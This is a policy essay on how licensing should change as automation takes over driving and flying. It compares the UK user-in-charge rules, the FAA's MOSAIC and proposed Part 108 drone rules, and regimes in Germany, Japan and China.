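Parliament wrote the offence differently. The Act's new offences cover anyone who "uses" a vehicle, or causes or permits someone else to use it, when nobody is in position to control it and no licensed company is overseeing the trip. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if someone dies. Being carried is not a separate offence. The friend who owns the car and sets it going is plainly at risk of prosecution, but it is less clear whether a friend who merely gets in is "using" it. The burden of proof has also moved to the accused, who must now prove that they did not know the facts and could not reasonably have been expected to know them.

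A user-in-charge who leaves the driving seat while the car is moving keeps the legal duties of the role until someone else takes it over or the system is switched off.

### A role that nobody could yet fill

The Law Commissions recommended seven new offences for unqualified or unfit users. The Act achieves much the same result more simply by treating the user-in-charge as the driver under every other law, so the existing rules on licences, eyesight, drink and drugs apply automatically. The immunity covers only the way the car is driven, which under the Act does not include the driver's "condition or qualifications".

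Much of the detail was left for later regulations. From 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026, the Department for Transport asked for evidence on what those regulations should contain. Its starting point was that a user-in-charge must stay awake and in the driving seat, and may use the built-in screen but not a mobile phone. It asked whether to lift any existing bans on what drivers do at the wheel, and what evidence there was that people can safely resume driving after a break. It also asked whether there should be a minimum transition period, whether transition demands should vary with the situation or the user, and whether every make of car should present them the same way.

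Three of the questions were about the licence or something close to it: whether users-in-charge should have specific training, what it should teach them, and how often they should repeat it or take a test. The government was evidently not sure that an ordinary driving licence is enough.

When the call closed, ministers still could not authorise a car. Under the Act, both Houses of Parliament must first approve a statement of safety principles, framed so that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A transport minister announced a consultation on a draft on 17 June 2026 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). According to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft contained ten principles and the consultation closed on 9 September.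 That month the transport technology association ITS UK, in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), supported the draft as a sensible foundation.

In September 2026, more than two years after the Act passed, Britain had detailed law on the user-in-charge but no car in which anyone could act as one.

### If the car can stop itself, why license the user?

The British position has a difficulty. The law requires the car to deal safely with a user who does not respond. If the car can do that, it should be just as safe with a user who cannot drive. An unlicensed person could sit in the driving seat, ignore every alert and wait for the car to stop. If the car cannot do that, the regulator should not have authorised it, because even licensed drivers will sometimes faint, fall asleep or panic.

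The best reply is that a car can stop as safely as the circumstances allow and still end up somewhere dangerous. The Law Commissions expected that the car would at least make a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. They accepted that some stops might be illegal or put other road users at greater risk. They decided against requiring every car to leave the traffic before stopping, partly because some British motorways have no hard shoulder, so a human driver in difficulty could not always do it either. They described the user and the automatic stop as two lines of defence. Stopping in a live motorway lane is a poor outcome if somebody could have driven the car to the next exit.

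Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car issues a transition demand once in every hundred trips and a fit, licensed user misses one demand in fifty. The car will then stop in a live lane once in 5,000 trips. With a user who can never take over, it will stop there once in a hundred trips. If each stop carries even a small chance of a serious collision, that difference matters.

But the calculation also shows that the argument works only if licensed users respond most of the time and then drive well. A bad takeover at 70 mph could be worse than a controlled stop. Being fit to drive that night may also matter more than being qualified, though the rule requires both.

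The second reply is simpler and does not depend on takeovers. Somebody must drive the car from the house to the slip road and from the last exit to the destination, and nobody thinks that person should be unlicensed.

This is a good reason for someone in the car to have a licence, but not necessarily the person in the driving seat on the motorway. Suppose a husband can drive and his wife can't. He drives to a service station, where they swap seats, and she sits behind the wheel for two hours while the car drives itself. They swap back at another service station. He has done all the ordinary driving, so the second reply gives no reason to object to her being in the driving seat. The only objection is that the car might issue a transition demand while she is there. She would be committing an offence under British law. Whether this should be an offence depends on how often cars issue transition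 demands and how bad the resulting stop would be.

Both of those could improve. The Law Commissions expected a missed transition demand to matter less as cars got better at finding a safe place to stop. A car that could always get itself off the carriageway would no longer need her husband's skills on the motorway, and the regulator could authorise that feature for use without a user-in-charge. A licensed company would then have to oversee the trip. Until then, the skill most relevant to her two hours in the driving seat is taking over a moving car at a few seconds' notice, which her husband's driving test probably did not cover.

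## Licensing only the skills that automation leaves to the user

A licence could also cover only the skills that automation leaves to the user. The couple on the motorway might have to prove that they can take over a moving car, but not that they can park one. Some driving licences already work somewhat like this, covering only cars with automatic gearboxes. The most ambitious attempt so far comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and concerns light aircraft.

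The FAA published its rule *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (MOSAIC) in July 2025. The rule covers light-sport aircraft, flown mainly for recreation and training, and sport pilots, whose certificate takes less training than a private pilot's. The FAA based it on a "safety continuum", in which certification becomes more rigorous as an aircraft's use exposes the public to more risk. Among many other changes, the rule created a designation for aircraft with simplified flight controls.

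### What a simplified aircraft has to do

Section 22.180 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets a manufacturer designate a light-sport aircraft as having simplified flight controls if it meets three conditions. Automation must control the flight path and power, and the pilot must be able to intervene only by means other than primary flight controls. The design must inherently prevent loss of control "under likely circumstances, regardless of pilot input". The pilot must also have a quick, safe way to end or change the flight that is protected against accidental activation.

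The pilot might tell the aircraft to climb to 2,000 feet and turn north, and the software would work out what to do with the rudder and the engine. According to *A Piece of the MOSAIC*, a commentary by the law firm Adams and Reese on the FAA's 2023 proposal, ending a flight could mean landing at once, returning to the starting point, diverting elsewhere, or hovering until a hazard had passed.

The 2023 proposal required more than the final rule does. It lacked the final rule's phrase "likely circumstances", and the FAA explained that automation would have to prevent loss of control in all circumstances, even by overriding the pilot. The final wording is more realistic, since no engineer can guarantee that automation will always prevent loss of control, but it leaves open what happens in unlikely circumstances.

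The first condition also surprised manufacturers. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reported that the FAA, in explaining the rule, treats joysticks, yokes and control sticks as primary flight controls, which simplified aircraft are not allowed to have. Several companies, including Skyryse and Jump Aero, had designed systems with a control much like an ordinary stick that sends requests to a computer. They had expected the new rule to give them customers who could learn to fly with less training. The FAA's reading has some merit, because a person who steers continuously with a stick still has to steer well, whatever the software does with the requests.

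### The airline captain needs a lesson too

According to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*, pilots at any certificate level may fly a simplified aircraft if they hold the right category and class rating, such as single-engine aeroplane or helicopter. But all of them, from sport pilots to airline captains with 15,000 hours, also need training on the particular model and an endorsement, which is an instructor's signed logbook entry that they are proficient in it.

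The draft of the FAA's *Pilot Certification and Operations for Sport Pilots* explains that these aircraft depend on automation rather than a pilot's hand-flying skill, so years of hand-flying do not show that someone can manage the automation. The FAA expects the skills needed to differ significantly between models. It sets no minimum training hours and lets the instructor decide when a pilot is ready. The agency issued the final version in November 2025, according to AVweb's *FAA Issues 3 Updated MOSAIC Advisory Circulars*.

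Under the draft guidance, the requirements depend on what the pilot has already passed.

| Pilot's existing qualification | Aircraft the pilot wants to fly | What the pilot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional helicopters | A simplified helicopter | Training and endorsement for that model |
| One model of simplified helicopter | Another simplified helicopter | Training and endorsement for that model |
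| One model of simplified helicopter | A conventional helicopter | Another practical test |
| One model of simplified helicopter | A simplified aeroplane | Another practical test |

The automatic-only driving licence is much broader. Someone who passes the European test in an automatic may drive any make of automatic car, because the pedals and gear selector work much the same way in all of them. Nothing yet guarantees that the controls of simplified aircraft will be as alike. One maker might offer a touchscreen with a take-off button, and another a set of dials for height and speed. If manufacturers settled on a common design, a single endorsement might cover them all. Britain's transport department raised a similar issue when it asked whether every make of car should present transition demands the same way.

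### Thirty hours for a helicopter that flies itself

The sport pilot certificate has modest entry requirements. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, lists a minimum age of 17, proficiency in English, 20 hours of flight training, a knowledge test and a practical test. For powered flight by day, the FAA accepts a US driving licence in place of a medical certificate, so the licence serves as evidence of health. Flying at night requires additional medical qualifications. A sport pilot may take only one passenger, even in a four-seat aeroplane.

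Helicopters are the clearest case of automation expanding what a license allows. MOSAIC lets sport pilots fly helicopters for the first time, but only models with simplified flight controls. Applicants need at least 30 hours of helicopter flight time, including at least 15 hours of training and 5 hours solo. A private pilot's helicopter certificate normally takes at least 40 hours.

The reduction in training is therefore smaller than one might expect. A sport pilot also needs ten more hours of training for a helicopter whose software prevents most loss of control than for a light aeroplane flown by hand. One reason may be that ordinary light-sport aircraft are already fairly easy to fly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control and maneuverability* (2025) bars them from requiring "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". Another may be that much of a pilot's training covers weather,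 navigation, fuel and other aircraft, which simplified controls leave largely to the pilot.

The FAA also limits the credit pilots get for flying simplified aircraft. Under § 61.9, reproduced in *Inapplicability of Simplified Flight Controls Aircraft Experience Credit*, a page by the flight-training company Angle of Attack, this time does not count towards certain experience requirements for private, commercial and airline certificates, although private applicants may count it if they take their test in such an aircraft. For example, a commercial helicopter certificate requires 35 hours as pilot in command of a helicopter, and hours in a simplified one do not count. The FAA reasons that higher certificates let pilots do more, including carry paying passengers, and so require more skill and experience.

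This restriction makes the narrow licence more credible. Without it, a pilot could spend 35 hours supervising software and present them as hand-flying time. But the restriction is harder to defend for someone who wants to fly the same simplified helicopter they trained in for a living, because they would apparently have to build up hours in a conventional helicopter that the job never requires them to fly.

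### A licence without an aircraft

This is still theoretical. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)*, a briefing on the pilot rules, said that no aircraft yet had the designation and that the agency had not determined what simplified flight controls would look like.

The technical standards have only partly caught up. On 16 July 2026 the FAA accepted industry standards for light-sport aeroplanes, gliders, gyroplanes and powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. AVweb's *FAA Accepts New MOSAIC Light-Sport Standards* reports that none of the standards allows a manufacturer to designate one of these aircraft as simplified. Lockwood's *FAA accepts ASTM standards for MOSAIC light-sport aircraft certification* notes that the FAA had not accepted a standard for light-sport helicopters either. The only helicopters sport pilots may fly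 are simplified ones, which nobody could yet certify. Gleim Aviation's *The FAA MOSAIC Final Rule Is Fully in Effect* (2026), a training company's guide, makes the same point. Kitplanes, a magazine for amateur aircraft builders, expected the helicopter standard in the FAA's next notice.

Manufacturers are already getting aircraft certified under other parts of MOSAIC. In November, the German manufacturer AutoGyro obtained the first light-sport certificate for a gyroplane (Ryan, 2026, *AutoGyro Secures First Gyroplane Certification Under MOSAIC*).

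Simplified controls are taking longer partly because engineers have not agreed on what the standard should contain. *Standard Specification for Indirect Flight Controls* (2026), from the standards body ASTM International, covers the electronics between the pilot's controls and the parts that steer the aircraft, but not the controls the pilot touches or the way the whole aircraft handles. In December 2025 a separate group began drafting a guide to simplified flight control. ASTM (2025) explained that existing standards gave no guidance on how pilots and automation should interact, or on how such a system should degrade safely when part of it fails.

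### Why a narrower licence doesn't suit every car

A licensing authority can remove permissions from a licence with a restriction or add them with an endorsement. The automatic-only licence is a restriction, and it works because the driver of an automatic car never has to use a clutch.

A level 3 car is different because it can hand the whole driving task back to the user. An authority therefore could not safely remove much from the licence requirements, and AAMVA's guidance on test vehicles removes nothing. If anything, the user needs an extra endorsement showing they can respond to a transition demand.

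A restricted licence would make more sense for the wife who sits behind the wheel only between the two service stations. It could cover motorway takeovers and exclude town driving. But she would still have to steer, brake and judge traffic after taking over, possibly at 70 mph, and she probably couldn't learn to do that without learning most of what a driver learns.

### The ultralight exemption

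American law also lets people fly some aircraft without a pilot certificate. Some of the newest of these aircraft are highly automated, but automation is not the reason for the exemption.

The exemption comes from Part 103, the FAA's 1982 rule on ultralights. Under the eCFR's *§ 103.1 Applicability*, an ultralight carries one person, is used only for recreation or sport, and has no airworthiness certificate. A powered one must also weigh less than 254 pounds empty, excluding floats and safety equipment, carry no more than five US gallons of fuel, and fly no faster than 55 knots at full power in level flight. Its pilot must stay away from towns and crowds, generally fly in daylight, and get permission before entering busy controlled airspace. In return, the FAA requires no pilot certificate, medical certificate or knowledge test, and sets no minimum age.

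Electric single-seaters such as Pivotal's Helix and the Jetson One fit within these limits. Their computers keep them stable, and a beginner can learn to fly one quickly. But a fabric wing with a small petrol engine and no computer gets the same exemption. If Pivotal added a second seat and kept the software, the aircraft would no longer qualify.

Part 103 limits the harm a bad pilot can do. A light, slow machine over an empty field mostly endangers the person who chose to fly it, which fits the safety continuum well. A later section covers the accident record. The same reasoning does not apply to a two-tonne car passing a school, however little its user has to do.

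### A button for the passengers

Emergency automatic landing goes further than MOSAIC in that someone with no training can use it. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, has a guarded button that a passenger can press if the pilot collapses. It can also start by itself. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, and announces the emergency by radio. Then it flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

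Autoland's first real emergency landing came on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to the operating company, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots put on oxygen masks, Autoland started automatically, and they decided to leave it on because of the mountains, cloud and icing. It landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Autoland had automatically radioed that a pilot was incapacitated, so some early reports assumed that one of the two had passed out.

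This was an impressive success, but it did not test an untrained person alone in a cabin. Nobody had to recognise the emergency and press the button, and two qualified pilots could have intervened if the system had gone wrong. A single landing is also little evidence of how often the system would fail.

Even if Autoland had an excellent record, pilots would still need a certificate, because Autoland handles only the end of a flight. The pilot still has to take off and decide whether to set off into a line of thunderstorms. Autoland also relies on controllers and other pilots to clear a path for it, which they will do for one aircraft in distress but could not do for every aircraft arriving on a busy Saturday.

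The Autoland button is a better reason to relax pilots' medical rules than to relax their flying tests. Regulators check pilots' hearts partly because a pilot who collapses may kill everyone aboard, and Autoland makes that outcome much less likely. It protects less against a pilot who is merely confused and never gives up the controls.

### When the simplification fails

Critics of narrower licences argue that people most need their rarely used skills when the automation fails. A pilot might go 500 hours without flying by hand and then have to do it in cloud, with alarms sounding.

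This objection is weak for an aircraft that meets § 22.180. The pilot has no primary flight controls to take over, so training with a stick would not help. Similarly, a driver who has forgotten how to use a clutch is in no extra danger when an automatic gearbox breaks, because the car has no clutch pedal.

The objection is much stronger where the old controls remain as a backup. The user then needs the old skill, probably in an emergency, and the licence should test it even if they hardly ever use it. They may also need regular practice, because skills fade (see the later section). Whether a licence should require a skill therefore depends on whether the user could ever have to take over the task, not on how often they use the skill.

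Simplified aircraft leave pilots with some rare tasks, such as noticing that the software is doing something wrong and ending the flight early enough. Automation can make this harder by removing physical cues. In August 2026 the FAA proposed special conditions for a Robinson R66 helicopter fitted with Skyryse's fly-by-wire system, which replaces mechanical links with electronics. *FAA Proposes Special Conditions For Skyryse Fly-By-Wire R66* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency wanted pilots to remain aware of the helicopter's control limits without the usual mechanical feedback. A good model-specific test would spend more time on such problems than on climbing and turning, which the software handles.

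Pilots will still be unable to handle some failures, so the manufacturer has to address those in the design. MOSAIC covers one of them by requiring that a sport pilot's powered aircraft, other than a balloon or airship, allow a controlled descent after the engine fails. Software failures are harder to anticipate, and the FAA does not approve the design of a light-sport aircraft. According to the FAA's *MOSAIC Rule Frequently Asked Questions*, the manufacturer signs a statement that the aircraft meets the accepted standards, and the agency may audit the first aircraft of a new model if it has the resources. The manufacturer's own pilots will also train the first instructors. A company that removes the stick would be responsible for the failures that pilots once used it to handle, and the company's own signed statement might be the main evidence that it can handle them.

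## Licensing the operating organisation instead of the individual

MOSAIC leaves a lot to manufacturers, but a sport pilot still takes a flying test. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a drone rule, Part 108. Under it, the company would get permission to fly, and its staff would not have to take a flying test or hold pilot certificates. The rule covers flight beyond visual line of sight, where the drone is too far away for whoever is controlling it from the ground to see. American companies have so far needed a waiver or an exemption for such flights, and the FAA (2025) said it wanted to offer a "predictable and clear pathway" instead.

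Congress gave the FAA 16 months from publication, until 7 December 2026, to finish the rule. On 3 December, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final text had been under White House review since 10 July. The details may therefore still change.

### What a drone company would have to do

A pharmacy chain that wanted to deliver prescriptions by drone would first need either a permit or a certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. The FAA could issue permits promptly for smaller, lower-risk operations. For larger or riskier ones, it would review the company thoroughly before issuing a certificate and supervise it more closely afterwards.

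According to the drone news site DroneXL (2025), a permit under the proposal would last two years and cover one of eight kinds of flying. A delivery permit would allow up to 100 active drones, each weighing no more than 55 pounds. With a certificate, the chain could run a fleet of any size and use drones of up to 110 pounds, but it would also need a training programme and a safety management system, which is a standing procedure for finding and dealing with hazards.

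The FAA would also have to approve the area where the drones fly. The chain would submit the area's boundaries, the approximate number of flights a day and the places where drones take off, land and load. It would have to show that its radio or mobile link covers the area, and have a procedure for a drone that loses the link. Flights would stay at or below 400 feet. They could pass over people, with tighter restrictions where more people live, but not over a concert or a crowded park.

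Next, the chain would appoint an operations supervisor, who has final authority over the safety of its flights. Both permit holders and certificate holders need one, according to NAAA, the association of American agricultural pilots. The supervisor must be qualified by training, experience or expertise. But Pilot Institute, a training school for drone pilots, points out that the company decides whether its supervisor is qualified.

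A flight coordinator watches the drones in the air and intervenes if necessary. The fact sheet lists this as a required post, but according to DroneXL, a coordinator is needed only if the drone maker's operating instructions require one. If the FAA accepts instructions that don't, the drone could fly with nobody watching it.

Where there is a coordinator, that person needs at least five hours' experience on the same make and model of drone in the previous twelve months. The operations supervisor, another coordinator or someone else the company considers qualified would supervise those hours. The coordinator needs no medical certificate but may not work more than 14 hours in a day or 50 in a week. One coordinator may watch several drones at once. The manufacturer would set the maximum in its instructions, although the FAA says it would evaluate plans to fly multiple drones case by case.

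The drone itself would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate, even at the maximum weight of 1,320 pounds, more than many small aeroplanes weigh empty. As with light-sport aircraft, the maker would produce most of the evidence. It would test the drone against standards written by industry and declare that it complies, and the FAA would accept the declaration. The design must have flown for 150 hours without a failure that led to an unsafe condition. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying two hours a day, would pass that total on its first day. The FAA could demand access to the maker's premises and data at any time.

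Under this arrangement, the manufacturer strongly influences how many people the pharmacy chain employs and what they do. A drone that needs no coordinator is cheaper to run and so easier to sell, which gives the manufacturer a commercial reason to conclude that its drone needs none. The FAA can reject that conclusion, but it would rely mainly on the manufacturer's tests to do so. "Corporate responsibility", the FAA's phrase for the model, therefore covers two companies, and the one that flies the drones may know much less about them than the one that built them.

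### Why the FAA would drop the pilot's certificate

The FAA argues that pilot certificates no longer suit the way these drones fly. The pilot of a crewed aircraft controls it from the flight deck and is responsible for its safety. A drone has nobody aboard, and as drones have become more autonomous, the industry has come to rely on technology rather than human intervention. The FAA concludes that responsibility should move from individuals to organisations, which would have to operate safely and make sure their staff meet the requirements.

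The proposal would also remove the controls that require a pilot's skills. Drones under Part 108 would need "simplified user interaction". A coordinator could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen to give commands such as a change of speed, altitude or heading. The design could not rely on a stick, yoke, throttle or pedals, or on the twin-joystick controllers that hobbyists use. A hand-flying test would therefore serve no purpose, as with simplified light aircraft.

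That makes a flying test unnecessary, but it is a weaker reason to drop a knowledge test. A coordinator who types in a new altitude still needs to know which altitudes are legal and who else may be there.

Part 107, the FAA's existing rule for small drones, normally requires them to stay within sight. Pilots need a remote pilot certificate, for which they take a written test on regulations and basic aviation but no flying test. The result looks backwards, because a wedding photographer who flies a two-pound camera drone over a lawn has to pass a federal test, while someone supervising six 50-pound delivery drones over a housing estate would not.

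The FAA gives two reasons for treating individual drone pilots and delivery companies differently. Part 107 drones, like traditional aircraft, depend heavily on the person flying them. Most of those people are also hobbyists or individuals working alone, who are less likely to know about airspace or the limits on flying over people. A photographer in that position has no one to teach her the rules or notice that she has forgotten them. A delivery company has managers and training records, and it can lose its permit if it neglects supervision or training.

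This argument is reasonable for delivery companies, but it fits badly with the proposed permit for recreational flying beyond visual line of sight. A hobbyist could fly one drone of up to 55 pounds as far as ten nautical miles away, with no operations supervisor, no minimum experience and no limits on working hours. No organisation would check the hobbyist's competence, and the FAA says a test is important in that situation. Perhaps the approved area, the single drone and the automation make such flights safe enough without a certificate, but that justification would not depend on corporate responsibility.

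### Five hours, 25 hours and 200 hours

Unions have attacked the five-hour requirement by comparing it with the 25 hours expected of commercial crews. An airline pilot new to a type of jet may need about 25 hours of supervised flying on it in ordinary service. But that pilot already holds an advanced certificate and has passed a test on the type, usually in a simulator, so the real difference in training is far larger than 20 hours. The jobs are also less alike than the comparison suggests, because the coordinator has no passengers and cannot hand-fly the aircraft.

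A training school made a better comparison, to the 200 hours of instruction that aircraft dispatchers receive. Dispatchers plan airline flights, follow them from the ground and share responsibility for them with the captain. The FAA certificates them individually even though they never touch the controls. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, a review of the proposal's wording in the trade publication Autonomy Global, a former licensed dispatcher asks for more accountability from the people who make operational decisions.

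Still, a dispatcher may be responsible for 200 people crossing an ocean with a storm at the destination. Part 108 drones are not allowed to carry people, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, and they fly low over an area the FAA has already approved. Two hundred hours would probably be excessive for watching them, but that doesn't show that five hours is enough.

The main weakness of the five-hour rule is that it sets a minimum time but specifies little about what happens in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone loses its link once in 200 flying hours. In five hours of ordinary flights, only about one trainee in forty would see this happen. The other 39 would qualify after watching only uneventful flights. An hour of simulated failures would teach them more than another twenty hours of uneventful deliveries. A company with a good training programme would presumably include that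 hour, but the five-hour minimum does not ensure it.

General aviation groups, which represent private and recreational flyers, want standardised licensing instead of letting each company set its own requirements. The FAA can reply that the drones differ too much for one test. The same command may do different things on a ten-pound delivery quadcopter and a half-tonne crop sprayer. MOSAIC addressed a similar problem with an endorsement for each model.

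But much of what a coordinator needs to know is the same for every drone model. The proposal lists subjects that staff must be trained in, many of which are also on the Part 107 test. The FAA could keep a common written test for those subjects and let companies teach the rest. It already runs such a test, and the cost to a delivery company would be trivial. The FAA's reasons for testing the wedding photographer do not really rebut this idea, since they show only that she needs the test more than a coordinator does.

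### People who want the joystick back

Some drone users object to the simplified controls for practical reasons. An engineer inspecting a cracked girder may want to move the drone half a metre left for a better angle, which is tedious to do by typing headings. A proposal published in September (DroneXL, 2025) would add a separate pathway for low-risk flights beyond visual line of sight. These flights would be exempt from the ban on manual control. A certificated remote pilot would be responsible for each one and would fly it manually or set a simple route in advance.

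The proposal includes both joystick control and the licence requirement that goes with it, which seems consistent. Allowing manual control without requiring any qualification would be worrying, but that is not in the proposal, and the FAA has not suggested it.

Solo operators have another reason to want their own route. The FAA would stop issuing Part 107 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight, so someone who now inspects power lines alone with a certificate and a waiver would have to become an organisation, at least on paper. They would need a supervisor, cybersecurity policies and a drone that the FAA has accepted. DroneXL doubted that the average user could manage the paperwork. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* was more positive, arguing that the permit route spares small operations the bureaucracy meant for large ones.

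Larger companies generally like the change of responsibility. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry's trade association AUVSI, welcomed both moving responsibility to the certificate holder and having the maker declare compliance. In Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, industry leaders also praised the shift. Their enthusiasm is unsurprising, since recruiting is easier when applicants don't need certificates. But Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight* for the think tank CSIS, observed that companies would also take on work that individual pilots now do for themselves, including training and proof of compliance.

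They complain about the hardware requirements and the uncertain status of the approvals they already hold. Aerospace America, the magazine of an aerospace engineers' society, reported that drone companies did not know how the FAA would treat their existing waivers. Autonomy Global's experts pointed out that companies had made hundreds of thousands of flights over densely populated areas under those approvals. That is a good argument for letting them continue, but a weaker one for dropping the certificate, because many of those flights presumably had a certificated pilot in charge.

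### Part of the burden moves to other pilots

The loudest dispute is about which aircraft must give way. At present, drones must yield to every other aircraft. Under Part 108, they would still yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their location and altitude over a radio system called ADS-B. In many places, a crewed aircraft that uses neither ADS-B nor an approved alternative would have to yield to the drone. The exceptions include airport arrivals and departures, the busier kinds of controlled airspace, and the most densely populated areas.

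Under the proposed Part 108 drone rules, the pilot of an old farm aeroplane with no transmitter, spraying at 100 feet, would be legally obliged to avoid a drone that may be the size of a suitcase and is hard to see against a field. FLYING's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* reports strong opposition from AOPA, which represents aircraft owners and private pilots, and from ALPA, the airline pilots' union. Both groups also doubt that the drones will detect other aircraft well enough.

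The right-of-way rule matters to licensing because pilots are responsible for looking out for other aircraft, and a delivery drone has no pilot aboard to do this. The drone company can use electronics for some of the work and buy some from an "automated data service provider", a firm that would keep drones apart by sharing flight plans and tracking data. The farm pilot, who is certificated but has no stake in the delivery business, must do the rest. It would be fairer to require the drone to detect aircraft that do not broadcast, at least until transmitters are cheap enough for everyone to carry.

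In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments for two weeks on right of way and on the equipment that makes aircraft electronically visible, apparently because it considered these matters unsettled (FAA, 2026). It did not reopen the question of pilot certificates. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft, according to Ryan.

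### Britain, Germany, Japan and China

Other countries have also moved duties from drivers or pilots to companies, but several still impose some requirements on a named person.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a "no-user-in-charge operator", a licensed company that oversees a journey when no one in the car has to be ready to drive. The Law Commissions had recommended that the company prove its good repute, financial standing and professional competence, and have premises in Great Britain. They expected its staff to respond to alerts rather than watch every car continuously, because a car that needed constant watching would not really be driving itself. The Act leaves most licence conditions to later regulations, so the qualifications individual staff will need are not yet settled. It does provide for the company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the safety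 information it gives the authorities and can be prosecuted if that information is false.

Germany demands much more of the individual. Its Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, makes the vehicle's keeper, usually a company, responsible for maintenance and organisation. It also requires a "technical supervisor", defined as a natural person. The supervisor does not drive but must be able to switch the automation off and approve certain manoeuvres. For example, if a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle could get past only by crossing a solid line, the vehicle stops and sends the supervisor a proposed manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it.

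The regulation that Germany issued under the Act in 2022 required supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's diploma, as well as training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. So a person needs more qualifications to approve a detour around a lorry from a control room than to drive an ordinary bus past it. That looks excessive for approving detours, and it may reflect how new the vehicles were. The Act also guards against supervisors' mistakes by requiring the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and to stop safely instead if carrying it out would endanger anyone.

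Japan comes closer to the American proposal. Under its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2022, a company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission to run level 4 vehicles without a driver. The company submits a plan for the route and operation, and the commission consults the local mayor. The company must appoint a supervisor, who watches the vehicles from aboard or remotely and responds to accidents and police instructions. The law does not treat the supervisor as a driver, so they do not need a driving licence, but the company must train them. The first permit, in 2023, went to a service in the town of Eiheiji, where one person could oversee three slow electric carts on a former railway line.

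China has gone furthest in licensing organisations to carry passengers on automated aircraft. In March 2025 its aviation regulator issued operating certificates to two companies, EHang General Aviation and Hefei Heyi Aviation, for EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat aircraft with no pilot on board and no controls for the passengers. The companies could begin with short sightseeing flights. The passengers need no licence, but the company certificate does not entirely replace individual licensing. China's national regulations on unmanned aircraft, in force since January 2024, require a company to have suitable remote crew to hold its certificate, and people who control small, medium or large drones must generally hold a licence. Engineers program the sightseeing route in advance, however, so the remote crew may have little to control.

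| Regime | Permission for the organisation | Requirement for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Part 108 (proposed) | Permit or certificate | Supervisor whom the company considers qualified; coordinator with five hours' experience if the maker requires one |
| Britain, cars with no user-in-charge | Operator licence | Staff qualifications left to later regulations |
| Germany, driverless vehicles | Approval of vehicle and area, with duties on the keeper | Technical supervisor with a technical qualification and driving licence |
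| Japan, level 4 vehicles | Permit from the prefecture's commission | Supervisor trained by the company, no driving licence |
| China, pilotless passenger aircraft | Operating certificate | Licensed remote crew under the general drone rules |

The risks these countries regulate vary. A cart moving at walking pace can stop almost anywhere, while an aircraft carrying two tourists has to land first. But risk does not fully explain the differences in their rules, since Germany requires a shuttle bus's supervisor to be an engineer, while the FAA would require no formal qualification to supervise a half-tonne drone.

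### Are the competence checks gone, or just out of sight?

Part 108 would require most companies to train their staff and keep records of the training, so critics who sometimes describe it as having no competence checks are wrong about those companies. The proposal would change who checks competence and who sees the result. Under Part 107, the FAA sets the syllabus for remote pilots, an approved centre runs the test, and the FAA issues the certificate and can revoke it.

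Part 108 would keep much of this under FAA oversight. A certificate holder would need the FAA to accept its training programme, and DLA Piper's summary of the requirements also includes validation testing, in which the company shows that it can do what its manuals describe. The FAA would not examine each coordinator, but it would know what the company taught them before they started work. This is arguably a better check on the coordinator's job than a general written test, because the company can teach coordinators about the specific drone they will use and how it can fail.

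With a permit, the FAA would find it much harder to see the check. The pharmacy chain would train its coordinators on the listed subjects and file the records in its own office. According to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), the operations supervisor would be responsible for ensuring that the training is adequate. The company would therefore judge the supervisor, who would judge everyone else. A careful company would do this properly, but one with 40 late deliveries and a coordinator off sick might sign off the replacement after five quiet hours, and the FAA would probably learn of it only from an inspection or an accident.

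Companies would have to report lost control, unplanned landings, certain malfunctions and any operation that causes more than $500 of property damage. They would also have to record who was assigned to each flight. An investigator could therefore find the coordinator's name and training file within a day or so of an accident, but checking the file only then does little to prevent the accident.

For recreational flyers, the proposal removes the experience requirement and the supervisor without making anyone else responsible for checking competence. In operations that keep a supervisor, there is no coordinator to test if the maker says the drone doesn't need one. Safety then depends on whether the maker is right and on the supervisor's arrangements for a drone that comes down in a garden.

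Moving the duty to a company also takes away the FAA's power to keep a negligent worker from doing the same job elsewhere, and better training records would not restore it. Suppose a coordinator ignores a low-battery warning because he is watching football, and a drone falls on a parked car. The company dismisses him, and he applies to a competitor in the next state, which knows nothing about the incident. He has no certificate for the FAA to suspend. The agency could suspend the first company's permit, but he no longer works there, and the suspension would stop prescription deliveries to all its customers.

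Airlines have less of this problem because the FAA certifies both the airline and its pilots. Britain takes a middle course with lorry operators. The company holds the operating licence, but most must employ a transport manager with a certificate of professional competence, and the authorities can disqualify a bad manager from working for any operator. Under a similar rule for drones, the regulator would certify the operations supervisor and leave the coordinators to the company. This would cost little, since a firm with 100 drones might need only one or two supervisors.

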